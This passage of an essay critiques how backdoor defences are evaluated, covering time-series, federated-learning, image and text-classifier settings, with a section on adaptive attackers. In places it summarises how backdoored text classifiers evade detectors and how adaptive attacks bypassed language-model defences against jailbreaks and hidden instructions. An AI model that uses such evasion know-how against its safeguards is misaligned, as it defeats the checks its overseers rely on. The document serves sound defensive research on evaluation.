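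Two further experiments would separate the effect of trusted data from the effect of the method. In the first, TimeGuard could start with the trusted 5% of windows that fine-tuning receives, instead of choosing its own first pool. The ablation suggests that this would help only a little. In the second, PDB could use windows chosen by TimeGuard's starting tests instead of trusted ones. If PDB still worked, its need for clean data would no longer be a disadvantage.

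Training on PEMS03 took nearly as long with PDB (3,073 seconds) as with TimeGuard (3,372 seconds). On the much larger GBA dataset, TimeGuard took 22,259 seconds, more than three times as long as PDB's 6,862.

The effect of tuning is harder to judge. PDB had more settings to choose from than TimeGuard, while ABL and fine-tuning had a single fixed configuration. Trying more settings tends to improve a method's best result even when the settings make no real difference. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of four runs will average 5.1% above the mean and the best of nine 7.4%. TimeGuard's 1.5% lead over PDB on ETTm1 is smaller than either figure, so different tuning or another training run could have reversed it.

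The earlier doubt about how Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings for Spectral Signatures also applies to the other tuned methods, including TimeGuard. It does not apply to Fine-Pruning's rule for when to stop pruning, which uses clean validation data.

Nguyen and colleagues also had more opportunity to refine their own method. They tested TimeGuard with many pool sizes, neighbour counts and training schedules under the BackTime attack on PEMS03, which is also one of their main tests, but published no such study for PDB. Tuning is still unlikely to explain TimeGuard's lead on PEMS03, because its average FDER stayed between about 0.77 and 0.81 across the pool sizes they tried, well above PDB's 0.64.

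### Machine learning for fluid equations

Weak baselines have distorted results in other fields, sometimes enough to reverse them. The best-documented case concerns partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change over space and time. Numerical analysts have spent decades developing programs to solve these equations, and many machine-learning papers claim to solve them faster than those programs do.

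In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether each comparison followed two rules.

One rule is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so timing it at high accuracy against a less accurate machine-learning method is unfair. The other rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation being solved. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

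McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed machine learning in seven of them. Lu and colleagues' method went from 24 times faster than the standard solver to 10 times slower. Tang and colleagues' method went from 12 times faster to between 35 and 500 times slower. Where machine learning stayed ahead, its advantage could still shrink from 1,000 times to 7 times.

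McGreivy and Hakim chose the ten papers with a focus on highly cited work and on simpler equations in one or two dimensions, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is better evidence of how common weak baselines were, though it depends on their judgement of what counts as an efficient solver.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of selective reporting. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers, 80% mentioned the advantage in speed or computation in the abstract. The comparison group was 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers for such problems. Only 8% of those papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere.

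### Random scores in anomaly detection

Anomaly detection in time series is an example closer to backdoor defence. The task is to flag unusual stretches of data, such as those recorded during a machine fault. For years researchers scored detectors with a rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any single point in it. The rationale is that one alert may be enough for an operator to react.

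*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the rule raises a detector's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

Point adjustment also raises the score of random guessing. In a series of 10,000 points with five anomalies of 100 points each, a detector that flags 2% of points at random has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of hitting a given anomaly at least once. With point adjustment, its expected recall is therefore 87% and its precision is about 70%, which gives an F1 of about 0.77, compared with about 0.03 without the adjustment.

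In 2022, Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could match the leading detectors under this rule. Years of apparent progress had been reported without this simple baseline. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) cites a similar finding, that random draws can outperform most of the leading models.

Researchers have since introduced several replacement scores, and recent work has tested whether they solve the problem. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that random predictions still score fairly high on some widely used metrics, including point adjustment. It recommends rerunning random baselines as the field changes.

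*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) compares detectors with no skill to the best of six real detectors on 250 series from a standard archive. A random detector counted as a success on a given score if it reached 90% of the best real result. The table shows how often this happened when Lyu kept only the best of several random attempts.

| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
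| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for near misses | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC, point by point | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, point by point | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The new scores held up well with a single honest attempt, but some failed almost completely with many attempts. The six real detectors were fairly simple methods, such as nearest-neighbour distance, and a stronger set might have been harder for random scores to match.

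Another remedy is to build the random baseline into the score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

A random detector then averages zero and a perfect one scores 1.

### What carries over to backdoor defences

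The correction for chance has a direct counterpart in forecasting, with the undefended model in place of the random detector. Subtracting that model's target error of 17.8 from the results under Random on PEMS03 leaves a gain of 86.9 for TimeGuard, 36.9 for PDB and 13.9 for Fine-Pruning. TimeGuard's multiple over PDB rises from 1.9 to 2.4, and its multiple over Fine-Pruning from 3.3 to 6.3. Omitting PDB would therefore inflate TimeGuard's headline multiple more than it would with the uncorrected errors. A full correction would also use the clean-trained reference as the value for perfect performance.

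McGreivy and Hakim's rule about equal accuracy also applies here, with clean error in place of accuracy. Many defences can trade clean error against target error. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, tried Fine-Pruning with limits of 1%, 10% and 20% on the rise in validation error. Publishing clean and target error at each limit would let readers compare defences at the same rise in clean error. This would not change the ranking on PEMS03 under BackTime, because TimeGuard beats both PDB and Fine-Pruning on both errors. It could matter for SimpleTM on the GBA data, where TimeGuard has a higher target error than PDB but also raises clean error more.

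Their other rule, to use an efficient standard method, is harder to apply. Fluid researchers had decades of good solvers to choose from, though the machine-learning papers often overlooked them. Forecasting has no comparable stock of backdoor defences, so the baselines there may be weak because the field is new, and even a diligent researcher might find no strong rival to TimeGuard. The best substitutes are cut-down versions of the new defence and simple methods that nobody has yet run, such as training a new model on the trusted data alone.

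Lyu's advice to report a single run, or to disclose how many runs were made, applies to any field where researchers pick the best of several. Nguyen and colleagues give one figure for each combination of model, attack and defence, with no measure of how much it would vary if they retrained the model. That hardly matters for a multiple of 3, but it means readers can't tell whether multiples of 1.01 to 1.03 reflect a real difference.

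Lyu's preference for precision-recall scores over AUROC does not easily apply to tests of backdoor detectors on forecasts. In the archive Lyu used, each series has one anomaly, which typically covers about 0.3% of the points, so a lucky guess can change AUROC a great deal. The backdoor tests seem to use about equal numbers of clean and triggered windows, which makes AUROC much more stable. In live use, however, triggers would be rare, and a detector with a good AUROC could still raise mostly false alarms.

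## What a win over a baseline establishes

A paper that introduces a backdoor defence usually has a table in which the new method beats several others. Going from that table to the claim that the defence protects a model takes four premises:

1. The attack worked on the undefended model.
2. The researchers ran the baselines competently.
3. The new defence's lead is larger than chance would produce.
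4. The attacks in the test represent the threat that an owner faces.

Even if all four are true, "protects" can mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

### The attack worked on the undefended model

A low ASR without a defence may only mean that the model performs its task poorly. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) reports such a case in network intrusion detection. The setting is federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains on its own data and sends updates to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant can use its updates to plant a backdoor, which in this case makes the model classify hostile traffic as harmless.

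On NF-ToN-IoT, one of Tusar and Sazid's three datasets, the undefended model had an ASR of 33%, while all the defended models had ASRs of about 100%. They attribute the undefended model's low ASR to a weak classifier, not to robustness. A model that has hardly learned its task may not have learned the backdoor either.

An attack that fails can also make a detector look worse than it is. When Abad and colleagues tested detectors on MNIST, two of their attacks rarely succeeded, and the detectors seldom flagged the attacked models. Abad and colleagues consider this reasonable, since there was little to detect.

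Testers can set a minimum ASR that a backdoored model must reach before they use it, so that they don't credit the defence with the attacker's failure. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) trained two of their three groups of backdoored text classifiers until the ASR reached 70%. Owners will also encounter failed attacks, so how often attacks fail is worth reporting separately.

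### The researchers ran the baselines competently

Researchers know their own method best and have little to gain from making its rivals work well. Honest mistakes are common too. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks in federated learning, lists implementation errors among the reasons results in that field are unreliable. It also points out that papers use very different values, from 0.2 to 0.9, for the setting that controls how much participants' data differ.

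Tusar and Sazid wanted to compare their defence, RepGuard, with a recent method called P4P, whose code is not public, so they rebuilt P4P from its published description. On their main dataset, the rebuilt version had an F1 score, averaged over classes, of 0.275, slightly below the 0.296 of a model with no defence. The P4P paper had reported gains in accuracy, and Tusar and Sazid concluded that its description left out important settings. They published the poor result but did not claim that RepGuard was better than P4P. RepGuard's F1 score was 0.683, which would have looked like a large win if they had listed the rebuilt version as an ordinary baseline.

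Missing code is a smaller problem for image defences, since about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed provide it. Even with working code, evaluators still have to choose settings. In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues ran every defence with default settings, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice, though they admit that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

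Their guidelines allow two kinds of fair comparison. Researchers can run every method, including the new one, with its default settings, or tune all the methods with equal effort.

Running both methods at their default settings tends to favour the new defence, because its defaults usually come from tuning on the data in the paper, while the baseline's come from other data. It would be fairer to choose the new defence's settings on one dataset and keep them fixed on the others.

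Equal effort is also not enough if one method receives information that the others lack. Tusar and Sazid tested a version of RepGuard that is given the attacker's exact trigger and checks each participant's model for it. ASR fell from 49% to 12%, with almost no change in the F1 score. Access to the trigger made more difference than any other component they tested. Nguyen and colleagues gave the adapted PDB a similar but smaller advantage by supplying the trigger's length.

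Abad and colleagues also propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would report. Researchers would not have to rerun the same methods, which would save a lot of computing, and it would be harder to leave out a strong competing defence. The list would work only if everyone used the same data and backdoored models, because accuracies on the same image dataset can differ widely between benchmarks, as they do between BackdoorBench and BackdoorMBTI.

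### The lead is larger than chance would produce

Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same defence can give a different result each time. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 model and the BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A table based on single runs could therefore rank such defences in almost any order. The variation may be smaller at higher poisoning rates, where the training data contains more poisoned examples.

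In one test outside image classification, a statistically significant gap between two defences lost its significance after more runs. In a three-run pilot on the network dataset NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, Tusar and Sazid found a large, significant gap between RepGuard+, a variant of their defence, and FLTrust, an older defence. After six runs, the average attack success rate was 40% for RepGuard+ and 59% for FLTrust, with a p-value of 0.20, so two equally good defences would show a gap at least this large in about one experiment in five. They therefore claim no advantage over FLTrust on that dataset.

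Winning all three of three runs is weak evidence that a new defence is better, because it would still happen one time in eight if the two defences were equally good. With six runs, the chance of winning every run falls to one in 64. Researchers can learn more from each run by pairing, which means giving both defences the same random seed and comparing their results within each pair.

The usual objection to repeats is the computing time they take, which applies most to large studies. The experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, and running all of them ten times would have taken over four and a half years. A single new defence needs far fewer runs. At the training times that Nguyen and colleagues report for PEMS03, five runs each of TimeGuard and PDB on all three forecasting models would take about 27 hours for one attack. Researchers can also save time by repeating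 only the experiments with close results.

Consistent results across different tests can partly make up for the lack of repeats. TimeGuard had the highest FDER in 32 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and attack, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the general claim that TimeGuard beats the adapted defences, but it does not support treating its narrowest leads as real differences.

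### The attacks represent the threat

Abad and colleagues ran the broadest check on how far a result carries over to new conditions, although they used only images. They tested about 15 defences against five attacks on three datasets and four model architectures, in over 3,000 runs. On MNIST, PDB and NAD worked well, and PDB left an ASR below 10% and a clean accuracy of about 99%. The table shows the results on two harder datasets. Its CIFAR-100 ranges cover averages at four poisoning rates.

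| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | ASR 21% to 37%, clean accuracy 61% to 65% | Did not finish within 10 hours |
| NAD | ASR 21% to 33%, clean accuracy 62% to 65% | Severe loss of accuracy |
| Metasift | ASR 8% to 68%, clean accuracy 9% to 13% | ASR of 1% or less, clean accuracy 66% to 80% |

Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, but it ruined the models on CIFAR-100. Tests on only one of these datasets would have made it look like either the best defence or one of the worst. Default settings may explain part of the reversal, since they may not suit both datasets.

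Results also depended on the model's architecture. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace cut the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer.

The poisoning rate can change a margin just as much. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after NAD was 9 points lower than after Spectral Signatures when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the data, and 70 points lower at 20%. A paper introducing NAD could have reported either margin, depending on which poisoning rate it tested.

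Abad and colleagues also measured how consistent each defence is across datasets. For each experiment, they took the ASR on every dataset and calculated its average distance from the mean:

deviation = (1/D) · Σ |ASRᵢ − mean ASR|

Here D is the number of datasets. For example, ASRs of 5%, 20% and 65% have a mean of 30% and an average deviation of about 23 points. The defence's score is this deviation averaged over all experiments, and a lower score means the defence is more consistent.

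Three defences scored close to zero, but I-BAU and Trap and Replace also reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing on ImageNet-1K, and PDB failed completely on that dataset. A low score can therefore reflect a model that no longer works.

Tusar and Sazid varied only the strength of the trigger, which in their attack is a number added to some of the traffic features. At a strength of 0.5, ASR was 40% without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At a strength of 2 or more, it was close to 100% in all three cases. Whether RepGuard appears to work therefore depends on the strength the tester picks. It may still be useful if it forces attackers to use stronger triggers that something else can catch. The results also depend on the dataset. At a strength of 5, no defence helped on their main dataset, but on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 the defences cut ASR from almost 100% to between 40% and 59%.

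Default attack settings can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors of backdoored text classifiers, which detected between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models in a TrojAI round. They then changed only how intensely the models trained on the poisoned data. More intense training than usual made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, and so did less intense training. In one case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Benchmark designers choose default settings that make attacks effective without much computation, but an attacker may care more about avoiding detection.

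Tests can also overstate the threat. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which each organisation holds different facts about the same people. An insurer might combine its own records with data from a clinic and a maker of fitness trackers. Published attacks on such systems report success rates close to 100%, but they all assume that the malicious participant can see the model's predictions or knows something about the insurer's task, such as which customers belong to the class it wants to imitate. Zhao and colleagues argue that participants would not normally have this information and that no existing attack is feasible without it. They built a benchmark, BVBench, to test attacks and defences under more realistic conditions.

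Abad and colleagues found that a defence that stops strong attacks does not always stop weaker ones, so testing only against unrealistically strong attacks is not always cautious. On CIFAR-100, a defence based on clustering left BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, with an ASR of 93.8%. Abad and colleagues recommend testing against both simple and advanced attacks. Researchers often leave out the advanced ones, as the newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021.

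### Attackers who know the defence

Once a defence is public, attackers can adapt their attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed language-model defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and concludes that success on a fixed set of attacks is not evidence of robustness. Jailbreaks and hidden instructions are not backdoors, but the same reasoning applies to backdoor defences. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can evade STRIP and TeCo, two of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues adapted to forecasting.

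Of the surveyed defences, 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with rates of about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Abad and colleagues say that testing against an adaptive attacker is not enough by itself to show that a defence works. How much the test shows depends a good deal on how hard the tester tried to break the defence.

Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard on PEMS03 against an adaptive attacker who knows both of TimeGuard's tests for suspicious windows and modifies the BackTime attack to pass them. TimeGuard's average FDER fell from 0.808 to 0.744, and they conclude that the defence remains effective. The next table gives the results for each model. The last two columns show how many times higher the target error was with TimeGuard than without a defence.

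| Model | FDER, ordinary attack | FDER, adapted attack | Multiple, ordinary attack | Multiple, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.847 | 0.751 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| SimpleTM | 0.875 | 0.754 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| TimesNet | 0.701 | 0.726 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The small fall in average FDER understates the loss of protection. On FEDformer and SimpleTM, the factor by which target error increased fell by almost half. A drop from a fourfold to a twofold increase lowers FDER by only about 0.12 points.

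On FEDformer, TimeGuard closed all of the gap to the same approximate clean-trained reference as before under the ordinary attack, but only about 62% of it under the adapted attack. The slight improvement on TimesNet means little, because the adapted attack raised that model's clean error without a defence from 19.5 to 22.5, so FDER included no penalty for TimeGuard's clean error.

The adapted attack was also somewhat weaker than ordinary BackTime when no defence was used, with an average target error of 15.3 compared with 14.2. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this attacker must make the poisoned windows less alike, which weakens the backdoor.

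Tusar and Sazid give a similar explanation for their adaptive test, in which a participant planted the backdoor while trying to look normal to RepGuard. ASR was 39%, almost the same as the 40% for the standard attack. The adapted attack was also slightly weaker on a model with no defence (79%, compared with 84%), although both figures varied a lot between runs.

Another possible explanation in both studies is that the researchers did not find a good attack. Nguyen and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by counting how many of the adapted attack's poisoned windows got past TimeGuard's tests. If many did and the backdoor still failed to form, then evading the tests weakens the attack, but if few did, the attack never evaded the defence. They plot these counts for the Random attack but not for the adapted one.

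A test designed by a defence's own authors is also limited evidence because they tend to look for weaknesses they have already thought of and have little incentive to keep looking once the defence survives. For instance, the adaptive attack on TimeGuard does not focus on poison that resembles common clean patterns, a weakness that Nguyen and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

The test still shows that one plausible way around TimeGuard reduces its benefit without eliminating it. It also sets an upper limit on how well TimeGuard resists such attacks, since an attacker with more skill or time could do at least as well as its authors did. If their attack had succeeded, it would have been much stronger evidence, because they had reason to hope it would fail.

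*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents before they answer, and tests it with an adaptive attack that the paper calls minimal. It concludes only that the defence performs considerably worse than the ordinary tests suggested, and says that the worst case remains unknown.

Better evidence would come from people with an incentive to break TimeGuard. Nguyen and colleagues have published its code, so others can try. They should attack the baselines too, because the adaptive test of TimeGuard has no results for PDB or Fine-Pruning, and an attack tailored to TimeGuard might work better or worse against them. An owner choosing between defences needs to know how each performs against an attack designed for it.

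Some model owners may reasonably care less about adaptive attackers, because redesigning a trigger to evade a defence takes skill and many attackers will reuse published code. A defence that stops only those attackers still has some value, as long as its authors state that limit.

### Four meanings of "it works"

Papers often move from one of the following conclusions to another without new evidence. The table uses TimeGuard as the example.

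| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Evidence for TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Better than these methods | Equal conditions and repeated runs | Highest FDER in 32 of 36 combinations, from single runs |
| Better than anything cheap | Simple methods and cut-down versions of the defence | Mostly beats fine-tuning; a version without its starting tests does nearly as well; no comparison with training on trusted data alone |
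| Effective in absolute terms | A clean-trained model given the same triggers | About level with an approximate reference for one model and attack |
| Effective against an attacker who knows the defence | Determined attempts to break it, preferably by others | One test by its authors, with reduced protection |

A defence's results can support the first conclusion but not the third. In Tusar and Sazid's tests, when the participants' data differed greatly, the ASR was 48% with RepGuard, 86% with FLTrust and 100% without a defence. RepGuard clearly did best, but nearly half of the triggered attacks still got past the intrusion detector.

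A defence can also be effective without beating a baseline. Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated two of the four audio backdoors in BackdoorMBTI. A new audio defence that did the same would be effective against those attacks but no better than fine-tuning, which takes little compute.

How low an ASR has to be depends on the use. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A defence that lowers ASR to 5% might be acceptable for a fitness tracker, but it would offer little protection to a network that attackers can probe repeatedly.

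Even an ASR of zero in a test does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues concluded after the TrojAI programme that repair methods can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. Models can also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, so a model may react to a trigger-like pattern even if nobody has tampered with it.

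### The case for weak baselines

The first defence for a new kind of data has no strong baseline to be compared with. Researchers can't be blamed for this, since nobody could publish a first defence if reviewers required established baselines. Adapted image defences are a sensible choice in this case, and testing them is useful even if they all fail, because the owner of a forecasting model might otherwise download an image defence, make the obvious changes and assume that the model is safe.

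When a defence fails on a new type of data, the failure can also show what is special about that data. After image filters failed on forecasts, Nguyen and colleagues suspected that dilution across channels was the cause. Results from the whole-window version of TimeGuard then gave much better evidence for that explanation.

TimeGuard measures how similar two windows are directly from their values, whereas many image defences use a model's learned representation of each example. On the Weather data, Nguyen and colleagues replaced TimeGuard's measure with one based on TS2Vec, a general method for learning representations of time series. Under the BackTime attack, average FDER fell from 0.874 to 0.833, barely above PDB's 0.827, and learning the representation took about 80,000 seconds. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that general-purpose learned representations are a poor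 guide to backdoors in this kind of data. The comparison is easier to interpret than the failure of a whole image defence because only the similarity measure changed.

A failed baseline is informative only if the method itself failed, rather than a poor rebuild or adaptation of it. Tusar and Sazid, for example, drew no conclusion about network data from the poor result of their rebuilt P4P. If an adapted defence fails without having passed the easy-case check suggested earlier, the result shows only that this version did not work. The forecasting results therefore apply only to lightly adapted image defences, and a more thorough adaptation might do much better.

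Authors can avoid most of these problems by matching their claims to their evidence. For example, a researcher who has developed the first backdoor defence for radar data might report that three lightly adapted image defences left ASR above 80%, while the new method reduced it to 10% on average over six runs. The paper could add that a clean-trained model had an ASR of 6% on the same triggered inputs, and that an attack the researcher designed to evade the method raised the ASR to 25%. Other researchers could check each of these statements, and all of them would remain true if someone later found a stronger baseline. A claim to "outperform state-of-the-art defences" would be harder to justify, because there would be no earlier radar defences to compare against.
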